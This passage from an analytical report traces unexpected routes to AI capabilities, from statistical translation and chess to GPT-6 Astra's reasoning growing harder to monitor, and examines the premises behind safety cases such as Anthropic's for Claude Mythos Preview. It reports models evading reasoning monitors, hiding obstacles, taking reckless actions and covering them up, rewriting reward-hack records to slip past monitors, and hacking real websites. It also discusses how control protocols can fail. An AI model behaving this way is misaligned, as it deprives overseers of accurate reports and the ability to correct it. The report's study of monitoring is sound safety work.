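The factor of two is relative to GPT-4, a model from 2023. Redwood Research thinks the models just before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, so Astra could be more than twice as deep as they were. For example, if GPT-4 had a depth of 120 simplified steps and Sol had 80, Astra could have 240, twice GPT-4's depth and three times Sol's. OpenAI has not published the real numbers. Redwood Research considers the public evidence consistent with greater depth having contributed significantly to the decline.

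A second possible cause is that Astra does more with each token. Better pretraining can let a model do more useful work in the same number of steps, much as a person who knows the multiplication tables needs less scratch paper than one who has to add. Pachocki says that as pretraining improves, models become much smarter even when they write no reasoning. Across several generations of OpenAI's models, control over reasoning has risen along with the ability to work without writing it down.

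Raschka finds this explanation more plausible than looping. He points out that GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of Sol, uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results, and that nobody considers Sol alarmingly opaque for that reason. *Astra is hard to monitor* replies that ability alone explains too little. It estimates that Astra's general progress should have raised its time horizon to between 5 and 9 minutes, well short of 31. That estimate informally extends a trend, and AISI's own figure may be inflated, so the unexplained gap could be smaller than it looks.

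The correlation OpenAI found doesn't rule out looping either. A deeper model would be better at working without written reasoning, and if that ability increases control, looping would raise both.

Training is the third possible cause. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise what Astra wrote in its reasoning. But training can also affect the reasoning indirectly. Pachocki explains that models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to avoid influencing the reasoning. According to the essay, recent training text may also contain many discussions of how AI companies monitor their models.

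OpenAI's most informative finding is that Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, whereas the March study had found that control fell with more of this training. A network's layers and loops normally stay the same during this stage, so the increase is hard to attribute to looping alone. Looping may still have given the model more capacity to learn from the training. OpenAI could test this by training two smaller models on the same data, one with loops and one without, and measuring their control at intervals.

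The cause determines what developers can do. If looping is responsible, they could use less of it. If indirect pressure is responsible, they could keep reasoning more separate from messages. If the decline simply comes with greater ability, it will continue as models improve, whatever their architecture. The essay calls that the worst case and expresses hope that OpenAI is wrong about the cause.

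### The pressure to add more loops

Many of the critics worried more about what would follow Astra than about Astra itself. Several safety experts told Kahn that OpenAI's example would make looping normal, and that other companies would take it further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Before the system card came out, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research described fully latent reasoning as a natural next step and wrote that Astra's reported design might be the worst single development for AI safety so far.

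Some of the alarm faded after Pachocki's reply. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had first called the report very bad if true. He then welcomed the news that the increase in depth seemed minor, but urged companies not to go further. Other researchers had thought the reaction excessive from the start, because looping lets a model do more computation within each token but does not by itself remove the chain of thought.

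Companies currently have a moderate commercial incentive to use looped models. Raschka describes a September 2026 study that compared looped and ordinary models with the same computation per token and similar memory needs. The looped models needed an estimated 7 to 18% less training computation to reach the same loss. That saving would matter to a company spending a billion dollars on a training run. A competitor that gave up the saving to keep its model's reasoning readable would bear the whole cost, while much of the benefit would go to others.

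OpenAI's researchers also want to avoid a race. Pachocki said he had replied partly to keep "confused reporting" from starting one. Tomek Korbak, who led the 2025 paper and has since joined OpenAI, wrote that he would love the leading developers to commit to never training a large model that nobody can monitor. In the system card, OpenAI promises not to accept further losses of monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model is well aligned, but it does not say where the limit is. Redwood Research has proposed that developers disclose how deep their models are.

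### What still holds for hard tasks

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published with the model, the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI bases this on a test in which Astra was asked to secretly solve mathematics problems while working on a programming task. The problems take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. It could solve them, but a monitor with access to everything detected the extra mathematics every time. OpenAI concluded that Astra is unlikely to be able to hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text.

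This is good evidence that the core of the 2025 argument still applies to long chains of reasoning. The test favoured the monitor in one respect, because the monitor had been told to look for mathematics unrelated to the job, and a real overseer would seldom know what to look for.

*Astra is hard to monitor* raises a more basic objection, which Korbak and colleagues had also raised in 2025. A harmful task may require a lot of written reasoning, but none of it has to look harmful. The difficulty of a task therefore does not determine whether a monitor will catch it. A monitor has the best chance when the model has to write down the reasoning that reveals the task's purpose.

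Monitors might also read a model's internal values directly. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared models that wrote out their steps with models that reasoned in internal states. Each model answered the same questions with and without a hint, and was counted as relying on the hint if the hint changed its answer to match. Monitors then had to detect this reliance from the hinted version alone. Reasoning in internal states was not necessarily harder to monitor. The kind of task and the monitor's access to the model's internals mattered more than whether the reasoning was written out. The most consistent monitor was a small classifier that read the model's internal values as the model gave its answer.

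The result is encouraging, but the test conditions were very different from Astra's. The models had about a billion weights and answered school mathematics and common-sense questions. Ferreira and colleagues had trained them to exploit hints and trained the classifiers on known examples. The monitors did worse on new kinds of common-sense questions. Nobody has a comparable set of known examples for the behaviour that worries safety researchers most.

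Reading a model's internals would also help developers more than outsiders, who usually cannot see them in commercial models. AISI had trouble obtaining even summaries of Astra's written reasoning, and up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks.

OpenAI released an updated model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company reported that the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces, though in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. According to the system card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), the model gave more signs of knowing it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These results give no sign that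 the decline seen in September had reversed.

### A risk named in advance

Unlike most of the earlier surprises, this one came after a clear warning from specialists in the area. In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues listed new architectures among the threats to monitoring and cited research on reasoning in "a continuous latent space". They suggested that developers weigh the loss of readable reasoning before adopting such a design. The Information later reported that one of the papers they cited describes a technique similar to Astra's. In a November 2025 talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak named the move to latent reasoning as one of four threats. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, a fictional company adopts neuralese in March 2027.

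This was real foresight about looping and latent reasoning, because it was detailed and gave them serious probability. The 2025 paper also recognised that fewer tasks would need written reasoning as models became able to do more internally, but it didn't estimate how soon. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports no known prediction of a decline as large as Astra's, and OpenAI's March study had found that one of the main warning signs was moving in the safe direction as training increased.

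A planner who took the premise as a permanent fact about transformers would have watched for a company to replace the transformer or announce a model that reasoned in neuralese. Neither happened with Astra, which still wrote out its reasoning on hard problems and, if Pachocki's figure is right, was at most twice as deep as a model from 2023. The planner would have learned more by testing each new model with its written reasoning switched off and recording how hard a problem it could still solve. Korbak and colleagues had recommended tests of this kind in 2025.

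## What the cases share and where they differ

Astra's hidden reasoning is the last of the six cases. All of them were surprises, but of different sizes and kinds.

| Capability | Expected route | Actual route | Who had foreseen it | Performance against trend | Mechanism understood now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, about 1990 | Dictionaries, grammars, meaning | Counts of words in translated sentences | Weaver in part; speech recognition researchers | Close to the best rival | Yes |
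| Answering questions, 2001–2011 | Hand-written facts and logic | Searching text | Several research groups by 2001 | AskMSR was near the top of its field | Yes |
| Many language tasks, 2019–2020 | A dataset for each task | Predicting the next token | A few believers in scaling | Loss on trend, some test scores not | Partly |
| Mathematical reasoning, 2022–2025 | Formal proof or hybrids | Written steps, with rewards for right answers | Zelikman and colleagues, but not how far it would go | Years ahead of most forecasts | Partly |
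| Exploiting software flaws, 2026 | Specialised program analysis | A general model, perhaps with security training | AISI was tracking the skill in general models | About 7 months ahead | Disputed |
| Reasoning without writing it down, 2026 | A new architecture | Disputed | Korbak and colleagues, but not how soon | Well ahead | Disputed |

The evidence is stronger for some of these cases than for others. Nobody had fitted a trend to translation quality by 1993, so the translation case uses a rival system for comparison. For software flaws, the evidence for the expected route is what teams built for one contest in 2016, which is weaker evidence than a survey.

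People understand the recent mechanisms least. A patient reader can work through Candide's calculations by hand, while OpenAI and outside researchers still disagree about why Astra's reasoning became harder to read. This is partly because researchers have had thirty years to study Candide and three months to study Astra, and because IBM published its method while OpenAI and Anthropic keep much of theirs secret. But it is also because IBM's researchers decided what each of Candide's probabilities would represent, whereas the developers of a language model have to find out after training what its weights do.

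### Somebody had usually said so

"Nobody predicted it" is false for most of the six. The harder problem was to tell beforehand which minority to believe.

In 1987 Jelinek and Lenat each led a small group with an unusual plan and a detailed argument for it. A funder looking for a promising result in a neighbouring area would have found one for each plan. Jelinek could point to a speech recogniser that used the same method, and Lenat to expert systems, which had worked well in narrow fields.

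Being right about one question did not make a forecaster right about the next. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Ernest Davis recalls doubting in 1979 that a world-beating chess program would need general intelligence. He was right, though he acknowledges that hindsight may have colored his memory. In the same review, written after Deep Blue's first match in 1996, Davis compares two works by the computer scientist Eugene Charniak: a 1974 thesis on how knowledge and inference help a reader understand a story, and a 1993 book on learning statistical patterns from large bodies of text. Davis considered the book valuable but intellectually conservative. He expected the thesis to have more influence in the long run, but thirty years later the statistical approach is far ahead.

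Even if nobody has any skill at predicting which route will produce a new AI capability, somebody will usually turn out to have been right. Suppose 20 small groups each back a different route and one succeeds. The group that backed it can say it predicted the result, but a planner who had picked a group at random would have had a 19 in 20 chance of being wrong.

A route becomes easier to foresee as it starts to produce results. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* argues that it would have been a lot to ask of anyone to single out the language-model route before GPT-2, but that people could have foreseen it as a possibility at some point between GPT-2 and GPT-3. That left at most about a year of warning before GPT-3. IBM was teaching its statistical methods in public eight years before it presented their use for translation. Zelikman's method came out about two years before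 o1, and the 2025 warning about written reasoning came 14 months before Astra. Warning times seem to be getting shorter, but four examples chosen after the event are weak evidence for a trend.

### Chess, where the expected route worked

This report includes all six cases because they were surprising. Chess is a useful contrast, because the first person to describe in detail how a computer might play it had the main idea right.

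Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) proposed that the machine look some moves ahead and score each resulting position. His sample formula counts 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, subtracts half a point for each weak pawn, and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move. If White has an extra rook, Black has an extra knight, and White has one more weak pawn but four more legal moves, the score is 5 − 3 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.9 in White's favour.

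The program then assumes each side will choose what is best for itself. In Shannon's example, White has three moves, and Black's best replies would lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6. White therefore plays the move that leads to +1.

Shannon thought that a program that examined every line of play to a fixed depth would be slow and weak. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, looking three moves ahead for each side means scoring about a billion positions. Even at a million positions a second, a speed he called very optimistic, this would take more than 16 minutes. He preferred a selective program that would follow only promising lines, as chess masters do. In one experiment he cites, a master chose a move after considering 44 positions. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, most programmers agreed with him until the 1970s, when faster computers and better algorithms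 made exhaustive programs stronger.

One of those algorithms, alpha-beta search, skips lines that cannot affect the choice. In Shannon's example, once the program has calculated that White's first option guarantees +1, it can drop the second as soon as it finds one reply that leaves White with less than +1. Looking six moves ahead for each side, with 30 choices at each move, gives about 5 × 10¹⁷ final positions. In the best case, alpha-beta needs to score only about 1.5 billion of them.

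*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes the IBM machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997. In its longer searches during the match, the machine examined an average of 126 million positions a second. At that speed, it would need more than 130 years to examine the full set of 5 × 10¹⁷ positions, but only 12 seconds to examine 1.5 billion. In three minutes, Deep Blue typically looked about six moves ahead for each side along every line, and it followed forcing sequences further. It therefore combined the exhaustive search Shannon distrusted with the selective search he preferred.

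In 1979, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and temperamental too. In the passage Davis quotes, he imagines the program turning down a game: "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." He was wrong that chess required general intelligence, because search proved to be enough. Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* quotes his later view that Deep Blue's skill reveals nothing about how people play, which may be true but doesn't make his prediction correct.

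Others describe chess as a surprise. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, says that most computer-chess researchers had been pursuing methods built on human understanding of the game, and that the success of "brute force" dismayed them. Both accounts can be right. Chess programs succeeded by the expected route if the mechanism is "search ahead and score the positions", but many specialists had not expected them to "rely mainly on the amount of search". Whether chess belongs on a list of surprises therefore depends on how finely the list's author describes the mechanism.

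### Why six surprises give no base rate

Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate the chance of an event from a short record. If an event has happened *k* times in *n* cases, the rule estimates its chance in the next case as

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The rule starts from the assumption that every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and it assumes that somebody counted every case whatever the result. Applied carelessly to six surprises in six cases, it gives 7/8, or 88%. But the six cases come from a much longer list of AI capabilities, and nobody has agreed how long that list is:

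| Capabilities on the full list | Surprises | Estimated chance that the next is a surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 88% |
| 7 (adding chess as expected) | 6 | 78% |
| 20 | 6 | 32% |
| 60 | 6 | 11% |

If chess counts as a surprise instead, the second row becomes seven out of seven, or 89%.

Someone who sets out to collect six surprising cases will find six whether the true rate of surprise is 10% or 90%, provided there are enough cases to choose from. The proportion of surprises on the list therefore can't be used to estimate the rate. With no usable cases, the rule of succession gives (0 + 1) / (0 + 2), or one half, which reflects only our ignorance of the rate. The list does establish that such surprises happen, including with capabilities people care about.

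A fairer sample would use a list of capabilities made before anyone knew how they would arrive. Shannon made such a list when he named eight kinds of machine that he thought possible in the immediate future, including ones that would route telephone calls, do symbolic mathematics, translate languages and orchestrate a melody. Translation arrived by a surprising route, but computers took over telephone routing and much of symbolic algebra using programs that people wrote for the purpose, which would have surprised few engineers. Eight machines are too few for a precise rate, and someone would still have to find out what specialists expected for each. Even so, such a list would be better evidence than any number of surprises chosen afterwards.

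### Smooth trends and changing mechanisms

A change of mechanism does not have to produce a jump in performance. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by AI Impacts, a research group on the future of AI, looked for jumps in the history of technology. It measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate arrived at once. In its example, a technology stands at 600 units and has been gaining 2 a year. Five years later it reaches 800. That gain would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate, so the jump is 95 years.

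| What AI Impacts counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Trends examined | 38 |
| Trends with a jump of more than 10 years | 20 |
| Trends with a jump of more than 100 years | 15 |
| Jumps of more than 10 years | 88 |
| Separate events behind those jumps | 63 |
| Events behind a jump of more than 100 years that clearly broke the earlier trend | 10 |

The ten events include the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats its figures as a loose upper limit for similar technologies. The data are also rough, and some judgements are subjective.

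*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers two AI trends, and neither contained a jump of more than ten years' progress. Grace remarks that the ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. The other trend was in image recognition, where a neural network called AlexNet won a major contest in 2012. AlexNet learned its own visual features, whereas earlier systems had mostly relied on features that people designed, and most of the field soon switched to neural networks. Even so, AlexNet's error rate was only a few years ahead of the previous trend. That trend was based on only two years of contests.

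Ten years is a very coarse threshold for AI, however. Mythos Preview's estimated lead of 7 months would fall far short of it, as would the roughly three years by which Minerva beat the forecasts on MATH. The study is good evidence against leaps of decades, but safety planners may have to deal with much smaller ones.

Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, show how a mechanism can change before performance does. By the 1980s physicists took the accepted theory to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin (−243 °C). In 1986 researchers found it at around that temperature in a ceramic, a kind of material nobody had expected to superconduct. Grace thinks this was surprising mostly for theoretical reasons, because the temperature was not radically above the trend. A year later a related ceramic worked above 90 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years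 of progress at the earlier rate. The record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and it then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year.

Translation followed a similar course, but more slowly. Candide was roughly level with Systran in 1993, and the large gains came later, as other researchers developed ways of learning from text. Fifteen of the 38 trends that AI Impacts studied had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a new mechanism matters more for how fast performance rises afterwards than for how good it is at first.

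A new mechanism can also improve for years without affecting the measure people are watching. Passenger liners held the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but they could not compete for the record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The first one to do this averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. If the Wright brothers' first aeroplane could have crossed the ocean at its top speed, liners would have matched it only about six years later.

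Jumps were more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. Those 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22, which included broader measures, averaged 0.7. If AI is similar, a planner concerned with one narrow skill, such as writing exploits, should expect more jumps than an index of overall ability would suggest.

### Data, computation and scale

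Several people have proposed a general reason why simple, learned methods keep beating carefully designed ones. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Pereira (2009) summarises an argument he made with Google colleagues Alon Halevy and Peter Norvig, urging researchers to stop acting as if their goal were elegant theories and to use very large amounts of data. Their full article notes that translation and speech recognition had done well because people already produce translations and transcripts for their own purposes, so nobody has to create training examples specially.

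This explains the first three cases well. Parliamentary proceedings, web pages and ordinary prose all existed before anyone thought of training a machine on them. It explains reasoning less well, because R1's reinforcement learning used the model's own attempts instead of existing text. A larger supply of text also doesn't obviously explain why a model would write down less of its reasoning.

Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, emphasises computation instead. In the recurring pattern he describes, researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program. This satisfies them and helps at first, but progress then levels off. Eventually a rival approach overtakes theirs by using far more computation for search or learning, because computation keeps getting cheaper. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

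Deep Blue fits this less well than Sutton suggests. Its chips scored positions using more than 8,000 features, such as pins, king safety and trapped pieces, and a grandmaster advised the team. Campbell and colleagues explain that after losing to Kasparov in 1996, the team decided the search was acceptable and spent the vast majority of their time on the scoring. They also more than doubled the number of chips, so the winning machine had both more computation and more human chess knowledge.

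The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that learning still depends on human ingenuity, but in different places. People designed the structure of the image-recognition networks that Sutton admired so that they would recognize an object wherever it appears in the picture. People also choose the training data and write the labels. Brooks is right about this, and it applies to R1 too, because somebody had to collect the problems and decide what would earn a reward. He also thought the rising cost of computation would make the approach unsustainable. So far it has not, and the largest training runs are still growing fast.

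A more serious limit of Sutton's lesson for forecasting is that it does not identify which route will succeed. In 2024 a follower of Sutton could have backed either AlphaProof or language models that reasoned in words, since both fit the lesson better than a hand-written theorem prover. But a planner needed to know which of the two would win.

Sutton is not sure that language models are an example of his lesson. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they clearly use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Patel suggested that such learning could start from a language model, which would give the system enough early successes to learn from. Sutton replied that starting with human knowledge need not be a mistake in principle, but had always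 turned out badly in practice. As of December 2026, developers have made a lot of progress with the approach Patel described, adding reinforcement learning to language models, and nothing has yet replaced it. Sutton gave no date for his forecast, so it is still open.

Jacob Steinhardt, who commissioned the MATH forecasts, drew a different conclusion from much the same history. He argued in 2022 that a large enough change in quantity often becomes a change in kind. A little uranium does nothing special, but enough of it packed together starts a chain reaction. In AI, cheap storage made it practical to learn from large collections of text. The Hansards would have been hard to use in 1981, when a gigabyte of storage cost over $100,000 in 2021 prices. Cheap computation later made large neural networks practical, and scale gave GPT-3 its ability to learn from a prompt.

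His fourth example is "grokking". Researchers trained a small network on artificial mathematics problems. After 1,000 steps it got all the training problems right but almost none of the new ones. With more training it learned to solve new problems too, and was nearly perfect by a million steps.

Steinhardt dated his four examples to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and inferred that such breaks were becoming more frequent. This undermines pure extrapolation, because a forecaster who extends past trends must also extend the trend of trends breaking. He conceded that his list probably suffered from selection and recency bias, and offered to bet that more breaks would follow. The spread of reasoning models since then would have helped him win. But the shrinking gaps between his dates are weak evidence that breaks are becoming more frequent, because a writer in 1995 would have remembered many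 changes from the early 1990s that nobody now thinks worth listing.

Sutton's and Steinhardt's views give planners different futures to prepare for. If Sutton is right, the next surprise will, like the earlier ones, come from using more computation and less human knowledge. Steinhardt expects future systems to behave in ways that nobody can discover by studying present ones, though he also says that experimental findings often hold up surprisingly well as systems grow. Neither could have predicted how AI would reach an Olympiad gold medal.

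### Routes that nobody considers

In 2006, the philosopher Kyle Stanford described a related problem in science, which he called the problem of unconceived alternatives. Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, but this works only if the right theory is among the ones they have thought of. Stanford argued that history gives little reason to assume it is, because scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence well and that later scientists accepted.

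Stanford's main examples come from nineteenth-century work on heredity. Darwin supposed that every part of a parent's body sends out tiny particles, which form the same part in the child. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might be alike because the same inherited material shaped both.

Michael Devitt replied that scientific methods have improved, so the failures of earlier scientists are a poor guide to today's. Anjan Chakravartty argued that an unconceived theory may matter little if it would keep the best-supported parts of the current one, as new theories often do. Stanford has answered the point about improved methods by suggesting that modern science may explore fewer alternatives, because researchers now depend on grants that their peers must approve.

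Forecasters of AI also reason from a list of candidates. In 2021, a forecaster might have given formal proof a 60% chance of being the route to Olympiad mathematics, hybrid systems 30% and larger pretraining runs 10%. That would have left no probability for the method that worked. Devitt's reply has some force here, since far more people are trying far more ideas in AI than in 1985, but so does Stanford's answer, because so much of the money now goes to variations on one kind of model.

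Most of the six cases were not quite what Stanford had in mind, though. The reviewer who dismissed IBM's statistical approach to translation in 1988 already knew of the idea, and needed to take it more seriously rather than imagine new possibilities.

The web is a better example. When Lenat and his colleagues rejected the online encyclopedia as a source in 1985, they could hardly have considered anything as large and repetitive as the web. Tim Berners-Lee proposed the web four years later to help physicists keep track of their documents.

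## Safety arguments and the mechanisms they rest on

People who write safety cases also reason from lists of the ways a system might do harm and the ways it might become able to. A mechanism premise is a step in a safety case that holds only if the system works, or its developers made it, in a particular way. Suppose a developer reports that a model failed fifty break-in tasks. That test result remains true however the model works. If the developer adds that the model could not plan a break-in without writing the plan down, that claim is a mechanism premise, and it would be false if the model could plan one without doing so.

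### Inability, safeguards and trustworthiness

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) describe four kinds of argument that an AI system is safe. They explain the first three by comparing the system to a robber who might steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant and can't steal anything. In a control argument, which relies on safeguards, he is in jail. In a trustworthiness argument, he could take the diamond but doesn't steal. In the fourth kind, deference, developers rely on the word of a credible AI adviser, though the researchers thought existing systems fell far short of that. They expect developers to rely first on inability, then on control, and then on trustworthiness as models become more capable.

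To make an inability argument, a team lists ways the model could cause a catastrophe and designs safe "proxy tasks" that the model should be able to do if it could cause one. The team then fine-tunes the model on human demonstrations of those tasks, to bring out abilities that ordinary prompting might miss. If the model still fails, the team must also argue that it will stay incapable while it is in use, and that attackers would not find a much better strategy.

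Training on demonstrations teaches a model to do a task the way people do it. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a model might be able to do a proxy task by some other method, which this training would not bring out. They also list chain of thought among the advances that greatly increased what already trained models could do. An inability argument based on GPT-3's failures at multi-step arithmetic would have held only until users got the model to write out its steps.

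A control argument is an attempt to show that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model or its user were trying to cause it. Some safeguards depend very little on how the model works. For example, a model on a computer with no network connection can't send an email. But a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning is useful only if the important reasoning appears in that text.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) proposes showing that a model cannot do a dangerous task without written reasoning, and that a monitor will catch it if it writes the reasoning down. Schulz is unusually open that his whole research agenda depends on reasoning models remaining the leading kind of AI. He points out that the chatbots before them led for only two years, and he has set up prediction markets on whether reasoning models will keep their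 lead.

A developer making a trustworthiness argument has to show that a model's good behaviour in tests will continue in use. Clymer and colleagues suggest having several models check one another, so that a single failure does little damage. Suppose a model attempts something harmful once in 10,000 tasks, and each of two monitors misses one attempt in 100. If the monitors miss attempts independently, one attempt gets past both in every 100 million tasks. If they always miss the same attempts, perhaps because they learned from the same data, one gets through in every million. Safety therefore depends partly on how the developers trained the monitors.

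### Anthropic's case for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview on the day it announced the model. The update assesses whether the model, acting on its own inside a company, might make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by tampering with safety research or copying its weights to an outside server. It does not cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes. Anthropic rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

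Anthropic's case is that Mythos Preview probably would not try to do these things, and that it was too poor at acting covertly to escape notice if it did. Anthropic thought the model might manage all of them with enough computation, no monitoring and the chance to fail and try again. Three of the premises behind this case concern how the model works or how Anthropic made it. Anthropic says only that many findings could make key parts of the assessment inapplicable to a later model. It does not name an observation that would overturn each premise, but its reasoning implies some of them.

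**Long step-by-step reasoning shows in the text.** Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model's written reasoning is complete or accurate. It claims only that if a model's written reasoning leaves out a topic, the model is not doing long step-by-step reasoning about it. As evidence, Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview can solve much longer mathematics problems with written reasoning than without. Paraphrasing this reasoning did not hurt the model's results, which suggests that it was not hiding a code in its choice of words. Meaningless filler such as "1 2 3" helped a little, but only with calculations that can run in parallel.

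Anthropic tries not to reward or penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, because a model under such pressure might learn to write reasoning that merely looks acceptable. But a technical error gave the code that calculates rewards access to the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected tasks in operating graphical interfaces, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. Anthropic does not know whether it changed how the model reasons.

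Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that the same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and that a separate, smaller error had already affected Opus 4.6. According to Webull, Anthropic's August risk report estimated that the problem affected at least 2.7% of episodes for two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

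The premise would fail if a model could do the dangerous tasks about as well without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic had not tested most of those tasks that way, and it concedes that some of them, such as doing subtly poor safety research, may need little reasoning. In one test, a model must complete a secret side task while a monitor watches. Earlier models almost never succeeded undetected when they wrote long reasoning, but Mythos Preview, also writing long reasoning, did so about 3.8% of the time. Five months later, AISI estimated that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing any reasoning, mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes. That was another company's model and a different kind of task, but this kind of measurement would put the premise in doubt.

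**The model resembles its predecessors.** Anthropic argues that its models up to Opus 4.6 could not have hidden a consistent harmful goal throughout heavy use. Because it saw no sign of such a goal, it infers that those models probably had none and that similar training would probably not give Mythos Preview one. It gives this argument less weight than before, because Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6 by more than earlier models improved on their predecessors. Anthropic also found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce subtle or consistent misalignment, but those experiments used the much weaker Claude Sonnet 4. It removed part of this discussion from the public version to protect its intellectual property, so outsiders can't judge how similar the training was.

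The argument also assumes that Anthropic would have noticed any warning signs. In a later post about cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic disclosed that a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet during tests, although the testers had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says that models hacked real websites in three incidents, and that Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI led it to review old records. The April document had already said that Anthropic's main monitoring system did not cover most evaluations, so the incidents are weaker evidence about how well it monitors ordinary use. Finding a hidden goal in an older model, or changing the training method in a way that affected the model's goals, would weaken the premise much more.

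**The worst misalignment leaves signs in training data.** If training rewards bad behaviour, the record of training should contain examples of it. In a test, Anthropic's monitors caught about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks, and every one of several datasets known to make models broadly misaligned. Mythos Preview then rewrote records of hacks that the monitors had reliably caught, to make them harder to detect. It never got a hack below the level that would trigger a serious alert in one attempt, but it succeeded with about 40% of them when given up to 50 edits and access to the monitor's reasoning. Anthropic considers the 50-edit test unrealistically hard, because it does not train its models against these monitors.

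The most worrying behaviour Anthropic saw does not fit well with the premise that dangerous misalignment would leave evidence in the training record. Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took reckless measures to get around an obstacle, and in rare cases seemed to cover them up. Anthropic attributes this mainly to accidental misgeneralisation, in which a model learns something unintended from examples that may each look harmless, and it would not expect to find direct evidence of that in the training record. It considers such misalignment less dangerous because it sees no reason for the resulting behaviour to be strategic or consistent. A model with a consistent hidden goal and a clean training record would disprove the premise.

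A less prominent premise is that copies of the model decide independently whether to misbehave. Suppose there are 100 good opportunities to do harm, and the model acts on each with a probability of 1%. This rate maximizes the chance of exactly one attack, but that chance is still only 37%. The chance of no attacks is also 37%, and the chance of two or more is 26%. Anthropic adds the last two, for about 63%, and argues that a model that attacks at all will probably give the monitors several chances to catch it. On these numbers, though, such a model is more likely to attack once than repeatedly. Copies that could coordinate secretly could also arrange to attack exactly once.

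Anthropic analysed six pathways to harm but does not claim that the list is complete, and it says that the range of such risks is not deeply understood. It claims only that these pathways, and others that the same measures would address, cover the vast majority of the risk. Its August report listed eight. Mowshowitz objects that dealing with eight known threats is little evidence that one can deal with an unexpected one, unless the eight were a "held out test set" that nobody had used in designing the defences. He also notes that Anthropic concedes many of its other claims would fail if its models turned out to be good at acting covertly. The August report raised the rating for this kind of risk from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

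### Laws that count training computation

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has to assess and reduce the large-scale risks the model could pose, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They have to report critical safety incidents, and the largest developers must also publish a safety framework.

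These thresholds are useful only if training computation is a good guide to capability. A common estimate of training computation is 6 × the number of weights the model uses for each token × the number of training tokens. DeepSeek's base model for R1 uses 37 billion weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. The reinforcement learning that turned the base model into R1, one of the best reasoning models of early 2025, added only about a twentieth more computation.

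Running a model takes roughly 2 operations per weight for each token, so R1 needs about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per token. Compared with its training, even heavy use on one problem is tiny:

| Use of the model | Operations | Fraction of training computation |
|---|---|---|
| One answer of 1,000 tokens | 7.4 × 10¹³ | 1 in 45 billion |
| One answer of 32,000 tokens, mostly reasoning | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1 in 1.4 billion |
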